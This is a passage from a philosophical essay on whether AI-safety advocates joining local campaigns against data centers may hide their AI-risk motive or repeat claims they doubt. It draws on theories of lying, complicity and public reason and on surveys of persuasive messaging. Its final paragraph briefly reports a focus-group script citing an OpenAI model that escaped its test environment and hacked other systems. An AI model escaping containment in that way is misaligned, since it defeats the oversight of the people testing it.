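An honest campaign can therefore have a dishonest member. How far that member vouches for the claim depends on what they do.

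Signing a petition is most like writing a joint article, since the text is usually taken to state the views of everyone whose name is on it. A signer who overlooks a stray sentence in two pages of complaints can fairly say that people sign to be counted and boards read petitions as head counts, so a signature supports the demand and not every sentence above it. That defense doesn't work when the only reason given in the petition is the wells, and a resident who signs it vouches for that claim. If the resident wants only to be counted and doesn't want anyone to believe the part about the wells, signing is not a lie under the traditional definition of lying, but it is under Carson's, provided that a signature counts as giving one's word.

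People who march assert little beyond their opposition to the project. Phil Hazelden marched with Pause AI in London among speeches he thought foolish, and nobody could reasonably have assumed he agreed with all of them. Chanting can mislead, depending on the words. Someone who shouts "Save our wells!" without believing that the wells are in danger misleads listeners, because the appeal makes sense only if the danger is real. Strictly speaking, the chant isn't a lie, because an appeal is not a statement.

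Whether sharing a post endorses it is disputed. Marsili (2021), in *Retweeting*, denies that it does, and treats reposting as an unusual kind of quotation in which the sharer points to the content instead of reproducing it. Prindle Institute's *Retweets, Endorsements, and Indirect Speech Acts* suggests that pointing to a post can also indirectly endorse it. "Do we have any beer in the fridge?" can be a request for a beer, or a plain question from someone writing a shopping list. Similarly, a repost from a resident who has campaigned against the data center for weeks will look like agreement, while the same repost from a local reporter may not.

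The resident can avoid the problem by adding a comment, such as "I doubt the bit about the wells, but come to the meeting". Without a comment, it hardly matters which theory of endorsement is right, because, as *Online Communication* in The Philosophers' Magazine points out, reposting raises a post's ranking whatever the sharer meant by it.

Giving money isn't a statement, so a donor can't lie by donating. The donor could still be complicit in what the campaign says, depending on what the money buys. Paying a lawyer to challenge a zoning exemption doesn't spread any claim about water, but paying to print the leaflet does.

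People who testify vouch for each sentence they say more plainly than in any other activity on this list. A resident who speaks only for themselves is responsible only for what they say, and they can say true things, such as that electricity bills would probably rise a little. If they open with "I support everything in the petition", they also endorse its claim about the wells. If they speak for the campaign, what they say becomes the campaign's claim as well as their own.

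Drafting the leaflet is the worst case, even though the drafter's name may not appear on it. The drafter chooses the words and means the public to believe them. The rest of the committee will assume that the drafter believes them too, so the drafter deceives the campaign as well as the public. The neighbors then hand out the leaflet in good faith, and their credibility suffers if the claim is refuted at the hearing.

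### Responsibility for what allies say

A resident who never mentions the wells may still share responsibility for what the neighbors say about them. The philosopher Christopher Kutz, who wrote a book on complicity, tries to explain how people can be accountable for what a group does when no single member made a difference.

Levine, in *Christopher Kutz on Complicity*, describes the Allied firebombing of Dresden in the Second World War. About a thousand planes with eight thousand crewmen took part, and the fire probably killed 35,000 civilians in one night. As many people would have died if 999 planes had flown, so each crewman could truthfully say that he made no difference. Kutz thinks each crewman is accountable anyway, because each intentionally took part in what they did together. Pauer-Studer (2018), in *Complicity and Conditions of Agency*, explains that this accountability depends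 on a "participatory intention", Kutz's term for intending to do one's own part in something shared. For example, one person might bring the wine and another the cheese for a picnic they are having together. By this reasoning, an AI safety advocate who signs a data center campaign's petition is not excused by the fact that it already had two thousand signatures.

The resident's best defense is that they joined only to stop the building, and that the claim about the wells is other people's business. Kutz answers this sort of defense with the example of Miriam, who has pacifist leanings but works in a university lab on technology that the Defense Department funds and will probably use in weapons. Miriam says that she only works in the lab. Kutz replies that her work makes sense only as part of the larger project, and that on some level she must know it.

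Pauer-Studer thinks this relies too much on psychology, because some people are so good at rationalizing that they feel no conflict. She asks instead whether a person's description of what they are doing is coherent, given the rules and purposes of the organization they belong to. If the campaign's only argument is about the wells, helping it win means helping that claim succeed, so by her test the resident's defense, "I'm only against the building," is no more coherent than "I only work in the lab." The defense is reasonable if the campaign also argues from noise, farmland and electricity bills.

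The resident's case also differs from Kutz's examples because bombing a city and building land mines are harmful in themselves, while asking a county board to refuse a permit is not. Here, the campaign's methods are what might be wrong. The neighbors who make the claim about the wells believe it, so they are guilty of carelessness at most. Kutz's principle still applies, because it covers harm as well as wrongdoing, and a false alarm can do harm. A family might pay to deepen a well that was never in danger. The uncomfortable result is that the resident, who may be the only person in the campaign who knows the claim is false, may deserve more blame than the neighbors who made it.

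On other accounts, the amount of help a person gave matters. A donor whose $50 prints several hundred leaflets has done more to spread the claim than someone who adds their name to thousands of others.

Donohue (2024), in *Silence as complicity and action as silence*, argues that judging complicity by people's contributions and intentions misses many silent bystanders. Someone who knows that a colleague is harassing students and says nothing may neither cause the harassment nor mean to take part in it, yet seems complicit. Donohue explains this by arguing that people have duties concerning one another's moral deliberation and can become complicit by neglecting them. If this is right, a resident who knows the figures and stays silent while the county argues about wells may be complicit without joining any campaign. But harassment is far more serious than a mistake about groundwater, and asking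 people to correct every mistake they notice would be too much.

### Correcting allies

In *The Duty to Object*, Lackey (2018) argues that people have a duty to object to false or unwarranted claims, but that it is limited, like the duty to give to charity. Nobody has to correct every error, just as nobody has to give to every cause. The duty is weaker when other people are already objecting and stronger for those whose objections carry weight, such as a pediatrician talking about vaccines. Lackey cites an experiment in which Kevin Munger used automated Twitter accounts to rebuke people for racist harassment. Only people rebuked by accounts that appeared to belong to white men with many followers cut back significantly on slurs.

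Sometimes the duty becomes strict. In Lackey's example, a cancer researcher hears a colleague speak hopefully about a treatment that the researcher has tried for three years and found useless and often harmful. The researcher can't decide to correct somebody else next week instead, because this colleague needs a fact that the researcher has.

In the county example, the developer's engineers will almost certainly tell the board that the site would use 0.6% of the county's supply. This weakens the resident's duty to say so at the hearing. But the neighbors have little reason to trust those engineers and might well listen to someone on their own side, so the resident has a stronger duty to correct the campaign than to correct the board.

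It is best to correct the claim in private, before the campaign prints anything. Telling the other members "I did the sum, and it's under one percent of our water" may be slightly awkward, but it could remove the claim for good. If the resident is the only member who has done the sum, they are in a position quite like the cancer researcher's. There is less reason to correct the claim in public, unless someone is about to act on it, such as the family with the well.

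The resident should at least answer honestly when asked, as Masley says most AI safety groups he knows do. That isn't always enough, because people who are sure their wells are in danger have no reason to ask.

One objection is that correcting allies this often would make coalitions impossible. Every alliance contains people who believe things their allies think are silly, and many neighbors of AI safety advocates would think that of their worries about human extinction. Lackey's account partly supports this concern, because she argues that people start to tune out someone who objects too often. A resident who raised the 0.6% figure at every meeting would soon have no say over the leaflet.

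But this is an argument against constantly objecting, and the resident can avoid repeating the claim without objecting at all. They can leave wells out of every speech they make for the campaign, and probably nobody will notice. Masley's version of the rule is similar. He wants advocates to avoid using the bad statistics to recruit, but not to shun people who believe them.

Declining to sign has a drawback when the campaign's only petition makes only one argument. The resident could ask the organizer to replace the sentence about wells with one about electricity bills, or could write to the board separately. If the organizer refuses, the campaign loses one signature.

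### Seven acts in the county example

Suppose the resident never mentions AI, still thinks the claim about the wells is probably false, and does one of the following:

1. Sits silently through a campaign meeting.
2. Gives the campaign $50.
3. Marches to the county offices among signs about wells.
4. Shares the campaign's post about the wells without comment.
5. Signs the petition.
6. Tells the hearing, "My family has drunk from the same well for forty years."
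7. Writes "this will drain our wells" in the leaflet.

| Theory | Where the line falls | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Traditional definition of lying | Writing the leaflet, or signing if the resident hopes the board will believe the claim | A lie needs a statement and an intention to deceive |
| Carson's definition of lying | Signing | A signature arguably gives the signer's word |
| Saul on misleading | Testifying, which is no better than writing the leaflet | Both aim at the same false belief |
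| Standard in *on lies and liars* | Marching | Onlookers will predictably mistake what the resident believes |
| Kutz on complicity | Giving money | The resident now intends to do their part |
| Complicity by contribution | Giving money, if it pays for the leaflet | The money spreads the claim |
| Goldberg on silence | Sitting silently, if the meeting is a real conversation | The others may take silence for agreement |
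| Lackey on objecting | Sitting silently, if nobody else there knows the figures | The others need a fact that only the resident has |

The acts don't get steadily worse from top to bottom. The remark about the family well contains no false statement, so on both definitions of lying it is more innocent than the signature before it, but on Saul's view it is as bad as the leaflet. A $50 gift may spread the claim further than a signature, even though the donor says nothing.

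One could object to the leaflet under any of these theories. The theories disagree mostly about the early acts, where the resident has made no claim and the question is how much they must do about claims made by others. Giving money or marching seems defensible if the campaign has other good arguments and the resident has told the organizers what is wrong with this one. Signing the petition as it stands does not seem defensible, because its only claim is the one the resident rejects.

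If the resident told the neighbors that they were marching because of AI, the neighbors would no longer mistake the resident's motive, and the remark about the family well would be much less misleading, but the leaflet would be just as false.

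## Whether public arguments must be the speaker's own reasons

Suppose the resident doesn't mention the wells and instead says at the hearing that the data center will raise electricity bills. The resident has looked into this and believes it, but it isn't why they came. Even if the company offered to pay for every new power line, the resident would still want the project to fail.

People often use sound arguments that don't move them, which is different from using arguments they think are false. A doctor who worries about a patient's lungs may mention what a pack of cigarettes a day costs, because the patient worries about money. The doctor has done nothing wrong, since the figure is right and it is a good reason to quit. But the patient knows what doctors care about, while the neighbors don't know what the resident cares about. A public hearing can also lead the county to restrict what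 someone may build, and some philosophers think that calls for more sincerity than private advice does.

### The demand for sincerity

The political philosopher John Rawls thought that because people in a free country never stop disagreeing about religion and morality, they should rely on reasons that others could reasonably accept when they use the state's power over one another. He called this public reason. Neblo (2014), in *Motive Matters*, gives the example of a Catholic who opposes abortion and argues from the value of human life rather than from the pope's authority, which many fellow citizens don't recognize.

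Rawls (1997), in *The Idea of Public Reason Revisited*, adds a condition about sincerity. People use political power properly only if they sincerely believe that the reasons they would offer for using it are sufficient. Bistagnino, in *Deliberation without sincerity*, complains that Rawls never explains why sincerity matters. Schwartzman (2008), in *Judicial Sincerity*, offers an explanation. It concerns judges, but adapted to a county permit it runs like this:

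1. Refusing a permit uses the county's power against people who may object, such as the landowner who hoped to sell.
2. Officials may use that power only for reasons that the people subject to it could understand and accept.
3. Officials can misjudge their own reasons, so they have to state them where others can check them.
4. If they state reasons they don't believe in, critics end up checking the wrong ones.
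5. So they should assert only reasons that they believe are sufficient for the decision.

Schwartzman considers an objection from the legal philosopher Martin Golding that a decision is justified if the reasoning given for it is good, whatever the judge privately believes. Schwartzman grants that an insincere judge can give a good justification, but argues that judges are more likely to give good reasons when they think the reasons are good, and that insincere judges keep others from challenging their real grounds.

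The conclusion doesn't require anyone to state the reason they care about most. Schwartzman imagines three judges who agree on how to decide a case. One of them thinks there are two good reasons for the decision, each sufficient on its own, and prefers the one that would extend the law. The other two judges reject that reason, so the first judge writes an opinion that gives only the reason all three accept. Schwartzman thinks this opinion is sincere and that nobody has grounds to complain about it. Disclosing everything relevant would go beyond a judge's duty.

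The judge still may not mislead anyone, and a resident may not talk about utility bills to make the neighbors think the resident is worried about paying them.

#### What counts as a sufficient reason

Schwartzman's standard requires more than true statements. In the county example, bills would probably rise only a little. If the resident doesn't think a small rise justifies refusing the permit, then "refuse this permit, because our bills will go up" is insincere even though the bills will go up. It therefore counts as an argument the resident rejects, like the one about wells.

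The resident could ask for a delay instead of a refusal. A small rise in bills may not justify a refusal, but it is a good reason to delay approval until state regulators make the company pay for its own power lines. Or the resident could say that higher bills alone don't justify a refusal, but that higher bills, constant noise and the loss of good farmland together do. Campaigners don't often admit that one of their arguments isn't enough by itself, but doing so would let the resident use it honestly.

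#### Whether the demand applies to residents

A resident who speaks for a few minutes at a hearing doesn't have a judge's power over people or a judge's duty to explain how they use it. Rawls probably wouldn't hold the resident to public reason, since a zoning exemption for a data center is hardly a constitutional question. He applies public reason to judges, officials and candidates when they discuss constitutional essentials and matters of basic justice. On those questions, he thinks ordinary citizens should think like legislators and hold officials to public reason, but he exempts discussions in clubs, churches and the media.

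The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Reason* explains that some critics would extend the demand to every use of political power, since ordinary laws also force people to do things. According to an abstract in *Two papers on Public Reason* (2010), Schwartzman later extended his own argument to citizens but rejected a stricter version that regulates their motives.

The critics seem right on one point, that speakers should believe their reasons are good enough to justify refusing the permit. Speakers can't refuse it themselves, but they are asking the board to. It would be odd if a board member had to believe a reason was good enough but the person urging it didn't have to.

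### Whether the speaker must be moved by the argument

Robert Audi, a philosopher who writes about religion in politics, defends the stricter version, arguing that people who call for laws restricting liberty should have adequate secular arguments for them and be motivated by those arguments to some extent. *Why Adequate Secular Motivation Matters* (2018) argues that most of his justification is unconvincing but that the requirement is correct, with exceptions. A similar rule would bar the resident from campaigning on utility bills, because bills don't motivate them.

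Neblo also thinks Rawls asks too little. On most of Rawls's formulations, a speaker only has to believe that someone could reasonably give an argument significant weight. Neblo wants speakers to believe they are offering the strongest public reasons they know of, and to take only positions they would still hold if they set aside their religion or philosophy of life.

Neblo worries about free-riding. Everyone benefits from a debate in which other people give their real reasons, but each person can gain even more by faking their own. Nearly every issue has a respectable argument on both sides, so anyone can find one to hide their real reasons. Neblo's example is someone who opposes affirmative action because they dislike Black people but can cite the same arguments as an opponent without that dislike. He compares people who fake their reasons to tax cheats.

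By Neblo's standard, the resident in the county example would have to speak up about AI. Fear of an AI catastrophe is a prediction about the world that anyone can examine, and nobody needs a particular faith to see why mass death would be bad. It is also by far the resident's strongest reason to stop the data center.

Rawls's account of public reason doesn't excuse a resident who never mentions AI to the neighbors. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Rawls wanted citizens to rely on widely accepted truths and uncontroversial science, and to leave out even elaborate economic theories if experts dispute them. Predictions about AI are at least as disputed as economics, so this restriction could exclude them too. But it covers only fundamental questions, and even there Rawls lets people bring in their wider beliefs at any time, provided they offer proper public reasons in due course.

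A requirement about motives is too demanding, though. People are often wrong about what moves them, and the audience can't check. The requirement could also exclude a good argument because of who made it. If the data center would raise bills, the board should hear that, even from someone who doesn't care about bills. Neblo's point about free-riding is still a fair warning. If every faction in the county argued about bills regardless of what it wanted, the board would learn very little about what residents want.

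### Arguing from the neighbors' premises

Rawls allows people to argue from premises they don't hold, which he calls reasoning from conjecture. He had in mind a speaker who starts from what someone else seems to believe, perhaps a religion the speaker doesn't share, and tries to show that it is compatible with supporting a fair democratic system. Rawls insists that this be sincere and not manipulative. Speakers must explain what they are doing and say that they don't assert the premises themselves.

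Schwartzman has also defended conjecture, and Bistagnino doubts that the two positions are consistent. If respecting other people means offering them reasons one believes, arguing from premises one rejects would be disrespectful. The disclaimer seems to answer this objection. A speaker who says "I don't share your faith, but it seems to me that your faith supports this" is asserting only that the listener's faith supports the conclusion, and can sincerely believe that.

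In the county example, an atheist resident could say to a religious farmer, "I don't believe God gave us this land to look after, but you do, so I'm surprised you'd want it under concrete." The farmer can see that the resident is arguing from a belief the resident doesn't share, and can reply that the resident has misunderstood the faith.

Conjecture is less suited to the neighbor's worry about their well, because that worry rests on a factual mistake. A resident who says "I don't think your well is in danger, but if you do, ask for a groundwater study before the vote" is being honest and useful. Ending the sentence with "sign the petition" instead would also be honest, in a way, but the resident knows the figures and should just share them with the neighbor.

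Conjecture doesn't help someone who wants to keep quiet about AI. Rawls requires speakers who use it to explain their intentions, and a resident who says they don't believe the campaign's main argument will soon have to explain why they joined.

### Agreement without shared reasons

The political philosophers Gerald Gaus and Kevin Vallier reject the assumption, made so far, that people need reasons they can all accept. On their convergence view, a law can be legitimate if each person has a good enough reason of their own to accept it, even when nobody else shares that reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with Albert and Betty, the only two citizens of an imaginary society. Albert's religion gives him a reason to support a rule and Betty's different religion gives her another, which is enough to make the rule legitimate.

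In a coalition, a farmer who wants to save farmland, a couple who dread the noise and a resident who fears AI can all oppose the data center without having to find a shared reason. However, their agreement isn't enough to justify refusing the data center. Under the principle in *Convergence Justifications Within Political Liberalism*, every reasonable citizen, including the landowner who loses the sale, must have reason to accept a coercive law.

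The convergence view doesn't justify making the claim about wells either. Gaus counts what people would be justified in believing after a "respectable amount" of good reasoning, not whatever they happen to believe. Anyone who compared the company's plans with the county's supply would stop believing that the project, as planned, will drain the wells, so the neighbors' fear isn't a reason in Gaus's sense.

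Jonathan Quong, who defends Rawls's approach, thinks convergence leads to insincerity. If Albert considers Betty's religion false, he can hardly be sincere in telling her that it justifies the rule. Gaus would answer that what people are justified in believing depends on their other beliefs, so Albert can think Betty is mistaken but still justified in her belief. Bistagnino objects that this is a controversial form of relativism and that it's unrealistic to expect every citizen to hold it. In the county example, the resident can avoid the problem by letting the neighbors give their own reasons.

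The legal scholar Cass Sunstein describes a less philosophical version called incompletely theorized agreement. People often agree on what to do without agreeing on the theory behind it. Some may want to protect an endangered species because they think nature has value in itself, and others because the species might one day yield a medicine. Sunstein thinks it is often wise to leave such differences unresolved, since a group that had to settle them first might never act.

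In the county example, this suggests a petition that reads "We ask the board to refuse the permit" and gives no reasons. People could sign it for their own reasons, and the resident could sign without vouching for any claim about wells. It might carry less weight with a board that wants evidence, but it would be an honest count of the people opposed.

Sunstein's defense of silence doesn't extend much further than that. The people protecting the species disagree about why it is worth saving, and no experiment will settle that. The resident and the neighbors have much the same values, since they all want clean water and none of them wants AI to kill everyone, but they disagree about the facts. Keeping quiet about a factual disagreement is harder to defend, because talking about it might show that somebody is wrong.

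### Elster's defense of hypocrisy

The political theorist Jon Elster argues that public debate can improve decisions even when the speakers are hypocrites, an effect he calls "the civilizing force of hypocrisy." Speakers who want something for selfish reasons can't admit it in public, so they claim to want it for the common good. They then have to adjust the proposal, because nobody would believe them if their principle matched their interests perfectly. They also have to stick to the principle later, when it may work against their interests. The result can be fairer than what they wanted at first.

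This could happen in the county example. Suppose the resident campaigns on electricity bills, and state regulators then agree to make the company pay for its own power lines. The resident can't keep complaining about those costs without looking foolish. The neighbors get protection from higher bills, partly because of a resident who never cared about the bills.

Neblo doubts that having to give public reasons restrains people much. He cites research suggesting that many politicians decide what they want first and then use polls to choose a justification. If one fails, another is usually available. He describes a farmer who opposes government meddling in the economy but makes an exception for the ethanol subsidies the farmer receives, on the grounds that the environment is too important to leave to the market. The resident could similarly switch from arguing about bills to arguing about noise,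 and then about farmland.

Elster's argument also doesn't fit AI safety advocates well. His hypocrites hide a selfish aim behind a public-spirited one, which improves the aim. The resident's hidden aim is already public-spirited, and more ambitious than anything on the petition, so hiding it does little to improve it.

The argument also does not support using false claims. The process changes a proposal to fit the reason people give for it, which improves the proposal only if the reason is good. If everybody talks about the wells, the company may offer to pay for groundwater monitoring. The county might accept, and residents would get protection for wells that were never in danger while their bills still went up.

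Bistagnino suggests a rule that doesn't require knowing what anyone privately thinks. People may support a proposal to achieve a further aim, as long as that aim is compatible with the reason they give. If it isn't, they are cheating. Stopping the data center to slow AI is compatible with stopping it to keep bills down, so the rule allows the resident to argue about bills. It would be cheating for the resident to tell the board "we'd welcome a smaller, quieter design" in order to delay a project they hope is never built.

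The rule also forbids relying on evidence the speaker knows to be false. This is a little too permissive, since a resident who thinks the claim about wells is probably false, but doesn't know it is, could still use it. Otherwise the rule is a sensible minimum, and it has the advantage that other people can often tell when someone breaks it.

### Forums that admit only certain reasons

A zoning board has to base its decisions on the criteria in its local rules. Suppose those criteria are traffic, noise, utilities and whether a project suits the land around it. A resident who talks about human extinction is giving the board a reason it can't lawfully use. If the members then mention extinction in their decision, the data center company has grounds to appeal.

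Such limits can change which arguments people make, as with phone masts. Under a US federal law, 47 U.S.C. 332(c)(7), local governments may not refuse a mast because of its radio emissions if those emissions meet federal limits. People who fear for their health therefore have a reason to object that the mast spoils the view instead. Some of them do find it ugly, but others would hardly have noticed it if they weren't worried about their health.

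The Supreme Court considered another excluded fear in *Metropolitan Edison v. People Against Nuclear Energy* (1983). After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, a residents' group argued that restarting the plant's undamaged reactor would cause people nearby psychological harm from fear of another accident. The group wanted the regulator's environmental review to consider this harm. The court held that the law didn't require it, because harm from fear of a risk is too remote from any change in the physical environment. The justices also worried that agencies would struggle to tell real psychological harm from disagreement with nuclear policy, which they thought belonged in the political process. Since the residents stated their real fear and lost, another group might reasonably conclude that it should argue on other grounds.

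#### Whether these rules excuse an unstated motive

When a forum's rules limit which reasons speakers may give, leaving out other reasons usually doesn't mislead anyone there. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares limits on public reasons to courtroom rules, under which a judge may exclude hearsay although the court cares about the truth. Everyone in the courtroom knows that witnesses leave things out because the rules tell them to. The same is true at a hearing if the chair reads out the criteria and asks speakers to keep to them. A resident who then talks only about noise isn't implying that noise is all they care about.

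This excuse is weaker when people can say whatever they like at the hearing and the board ignores what it can't use. The resident could say, "I'm mainly here about AI, which I know you can't consider, so I'll talk about noise." That takes a few seconds and doesn't ask the board to do anything improper. An opponent of a phone mast has more reason to be careful, because the phone company might use a similar remark to argue that the complaint about the view was only a pretext.

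The excuse that zoning rules limit what a resident can say applies only at the hearing. Those rules don't limit what the resident can tell the neighbors at a planning meeting the night before.

#### Whether they excuse a rejected argument

Public arguments don't have to be the speaker's own reasons, but the speaker must believe them. Someone who finds a phone mast ugly can tell the board so, even if they would never have complained without another reason, but someone who doesn't mind how it looks can't. Limits on which arguments the board will consider don't excuse false ones, just as a witness who may not repeat what a friend told them may not claim to have seen it instead. A narrow list of criteria arguably makes a false claim worse, because the board has fewer other reasons to weigh against it. Lying about taste is tempting because nobody can check it, whereas anyone can check a claim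 about wells.

An AI safety advocate might answer that people needn't be honest under a rule so absurd that it lets them talk about traffic but not about the possible death of everyone on Earth. This is an argument for lying in an emergency, and if it worked, it would also justify lying to a board that could consider anything. It is weak in the county example, because refusing one data center would barely slow AI. Advocates can also give their real reason to the New York legislature and Congress, which have both taken up data center bills and aren't limited to the reasons a zoning board may consider.

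Board members are less free than the people who speak to them to give reasons that aren't their own. Suppose the resident privately persuades one member that AI is dangerous, and that member votes against the project and gives traffic as the reason. The member is using the county's power, so Schwartzman's demand applies in full. Unless the member believes traffic alone would justify a refusal, the landowner has received a false explanation.

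## The case for leaving the AI-risk motive unstated

The resident in the county example could tell the neighbors about AI in one sentence. An advocate who would rather not can defend that choice with an argument like this:

1. Advanced AI could kill everyone or permanently take control of the future away from humans.
2. Data center campaigns make that less likely.
3. The campaigns would be weaker if AI safety advocates said why they had joined.
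4. Keeping quiet about a motive isn't lying.
5. So advocates may keep quiet about AI, and perhaps they ought to.

The argument applies only to the motive. It doesn't justify signing a petition that says the project will drain the wells, because the resident would be vouching for a false claim, whatever their reason for signing.

The case for silence also supports two different conclusions. If silence is harmless, advocates may keep quiet however dangerous AI is. Voters don't have to explain their votes, and a neighbor who opposes the data center partly because the landowner once cheated him doesn't have to tell the board. The danger matters only if advocates ought to keep quiet, or if silence is a little dishonest but justified, so an advocate who defends silence by citing the risk of extinction partly concedes that it needs an excuse.

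### What the stakes can justify

About 8 billion people are alive today. If a campaign lowered the chance of human extinction by one in a billion, it would save eight lives on average, before counting anyone not yet born. A neighbor later feeling a little misled seems a small harm by comparison.

But by the same calculation, a campaign that raised the chance of extinction by one in a billion would cause eight deaths in expectation, and nobody can measure a change that small. The stakes make it important to find out whether data center campaigns help, but they aren't evidence that the campaigns do.

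The stakes would also justify worse acts than silence. If eight lives excuse silence, they excuse lying about the wells, and perhaps bribing a board member. Most advocates would refuse to go that far, either because they think some acts are wrong whatever they achieve or because they expect a movement that does to fail. Either way, they need to explain why silence is more acceptable than a lie.

### Whether the campaigns reduce the risk

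If Arvind Narayanan is right that a one-year state ban would delay AI development by 5 to 10 hours, New York's pause on permits delays it by less than half a day. The delay is probably even shorter, because developers can build elsewhere and the pause covers only data centers that use at least 50 megawatts, according to Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight*.

Blocking one building in one county would cause a far shorter delay. Even if all fifty states banned data centers for a year and the delays added up, the total would be between 10 and 21 days. This sum is crude, since Virginia has many more data centers than Vermont, but it gives a rough sense of scale.

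Masley tentatively suggests that the campaigns could even do harm. They mostly block data centers that run finished models for the public, while the companies go on training more powerful models elsewhere. People would then have less experience of what AI can do just as it became more dangerous. Politicians who back a moratorium may get credit for being tough on AI, which could make further laws on the models themselves seem unnecessary. Campaigns could also push computing abroad or into smaller buildings, where governments would find it harder to monitor.

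The best reply is that the campaigns matter because they build a political movement. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a post by a technology founder who is new to AI safety, makes this case. It argues that lobbyists tend to win when few voters are paying attention, but that money counts for less once an issue starts to decide elections. Its main example is Molly Russell, a British teenager whose death a coroner blamed partly on online content. Her father's campaign about Instagram helped lead to the Online Safety Act, which covers far more than the harm that prompted it. Parliament has kept the law despite a repeal petition signed by more than half a million people. The hope is that anger about data centers could similarly lead to independent testing of AI models and mandatory reports of dangerous incidents. The post admits that nobody has shown this will happen.

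Masley accepts part of this reply. He says the main way he could be badly wrong is if the local fights build up to a national moratorium with strict export controls.

The reply is plausible, but it makes silence harder to defend. If the campaigns help by getting voters to demand rules for AI, somebody has to talk to those voters about AI. Molly Russell's father, for example, said publicly what he thought had harmed his daughter. A resident who talks only about utility bills may help to stop a data center, but that delays AI by almost no time.

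A defender of silence could answer that advocates should build the movement first and explain themselves later. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* recommends something close to this, though its advice is about which harms to lead with, not about hiding a motive. It suggests that people who start out worried about one harm may go on to learn about others. That would justify keeping quiet for a while only if the neighbors don't mind finding out later.

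### Whether naming AI risk would weaken a campaign

In studies of which arguments about AI persuade people, arguments about extinction have done badly. These studies are the best evidence for leaving the AI-risk motive unstated, although they are less direct evidence than they seem.

#### Extinction compared with jobs and children

For *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,063 Americans online in October 2025 to find out which messages would make people most likely to take action, such as signing a petition. They wrote 18 messages, three each on jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk.

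Each person answered 15 questions. Each question showed four of the 18 messages, picked at random, and asked which was the most compelling and which was the least. A person saw each message about three times on average, usually alongside different ones, and the researchers combined everyone's choices to rank the messages. The advantage of this method, called maximum difference scaling, is that people have to choose, whereas they often give everything high marks when they rate messages one at a time.

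Of the six themes, jobs scored highest, children also scored well, and existential risk scored lowest. Respondents aged 18 to 24 ranked existential risk fourth, but most other groups ranked it last or second to last.

These scores are relative, so they can't show that talking about extinction puts anyone off. A person can like every message and still pick one as the worst. Trippenbach and colleagues also didn't test an environmental theme, so they didn't compare extinction with the water, electricity bills and emissions that the resident's neighbors are talking about. Three messages are not many to judge a theme by, and one about an AI therapist did badly enough to pull down the average for mental health.

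The paper suggests that extinction fails to move people because they avoid thinking about their own deaths, underestimate exponential growth, and struggle to engage with dangers unlike anything they have lived through. The survey didn't test these explanations. If they are right, few people would come to a meeting about extinction. But it doesn't follow that someone who came because she was worried about her well would leave if she learned that the person beside her had come because of AI.

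The authors work for the Seismic Foundation, which studies public opinion about AI; Blue State, a campaign agency; and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. They take the risk of extinction seriously and want the public to demand regulation, so they had no obvious reason to want that message to fail. But the low score supports the strategy they were arguing for.

#### Extinction compared with the environment

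Social Change Lab, a British group that studies protest movements, ran a trial much closer to the county example, because it included both arguments. In March 2026 it tested 11 arguments about AI on 3,467 British adults. In an article for Waging Nonviolence, the lab reports that environmental harm was the "strongest predictor of willingness to act" and that extinction came last. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* gives index scores of 100 for the environment, 58 for job losses and 14 for extinction. By the end, more than a quarter of the participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation.

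"Predictor" could mean that the lab randomly assigned people different arguments and found that those who read about the environment were more willing to act. In that case, the argument probably caused the difference. It could also mean that people who were more worried about the environment were more willing to act, which might show only that environmentalists are more likely to sign petitions.

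The first reading is more likely. The lab randomized the trial and registered its plans beforehand. It had also proposed giving different arguments to different groups in an earlier funding request on Manifund, a site where projects look for donors. But that plan had eight groups in each of two countries, so the lab changed at least part of the design, and the published summaries don't show for certain which reading is right. The lab also found that anger was the emotion most closely tied to action. This is almost certainly a correlation, because researchers can choose what people read but not whether it makes them angry.

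The size of the difference is also unclear. A score of 14 for the extinction argument, on an index that gives the top argument 100, doesn't mean that people who read about extinction were only 14% as likely to act. If each participant read only one argument, each argument had about 300 readers. With groups that small, the share who signed the petition would have to differ by about seven percentage points between two arguments for chance to be an unlikely explanation.

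The funding request on Manifund was for $52,750 to produce evidence that AI safety campaigners could use immediately. It doesn't show who eventually paid for the trial, but it lists the lab's recent funders, including the Climate Emergency Fund. According to Waging Nonviolence, the fund has put more than a third of its 2026 grants into groups organizing around data centers and AI. The article urges other funders to do the same. The trial's result suits the fund, though that doesn't make it wrong.

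*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* offers rougher evidence by contrasting the about 300 people at Pause AI's London protest with a petition in a small Pennsylvania town that got more than 1,800 signatures and stopped a data center. The comparison isn't quite fair, because signing a petition takes a minute and going to a march can take all day. The crowds at zoning meetings are better evidence, since attending takes an evening.

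#### What environmental messages do to views of AI

In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) randomly assigned 2,142 Americans to read a short text about AI's environmental benefits, one about its energy use and emissions, or nothing. They told some readers that the information came from a scientist and others that it came from a journalist.

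Participants rated AI's effects on scales from -100 to 100. Those who read the negative text rated AI's effect on the environment about 29 points lower, and its effect on humanity about 10 points lower, than those who read nothing. This suggests that hearing about energy use makes people gloomier about AI in general, which would help an advocate who wants to talk only about the environment.

The effect on policy views was weaker. The negative text raised support for stricter environmental regulation of AI companies by about 5 points, which was statistically significant on the planned one-sided test but would narrowly miss the usual cutoff on a two-sided test. The question was about environmental rules, so the result doesn't show that people would support limits on dangerous models. And since nobody read about extinction, the experiment doesn't show whether that argument works better than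 the environmental one.

It made little difference whether the information came from a scientist or a journalist. Neither had an obvious reason to exaggerate, so this result doesn't show that people don't care who is speaking. The study didn't test a scientist who also said they wanted the data centers stopped because AI may kill us all. Canada's Social Sciences and Humanities Research Council, a public funder with no obvious stake in data center campaigns, paid for the study.

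#### A script that names catastrophe

Some recent evidence supports the opposite view. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups in July and August 2026, in which people turned a dial to show how they felt about a script as they heard it. The script began with present problems, including jobs, harm to children and data centers, and then turned to catastrophic risk. It ended with proposals for regulation, including giving citizens more say over data centers.

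The July script cited Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, to support its warnings of catastrophe. This was fairly convincing to liberals but not to conservatives. For August, Engagious replaced those warnings with a real incident in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment and hacked other systems. The new version was much more persuasive, and it horrified many participants, most of whom hadn't heard of the incident.

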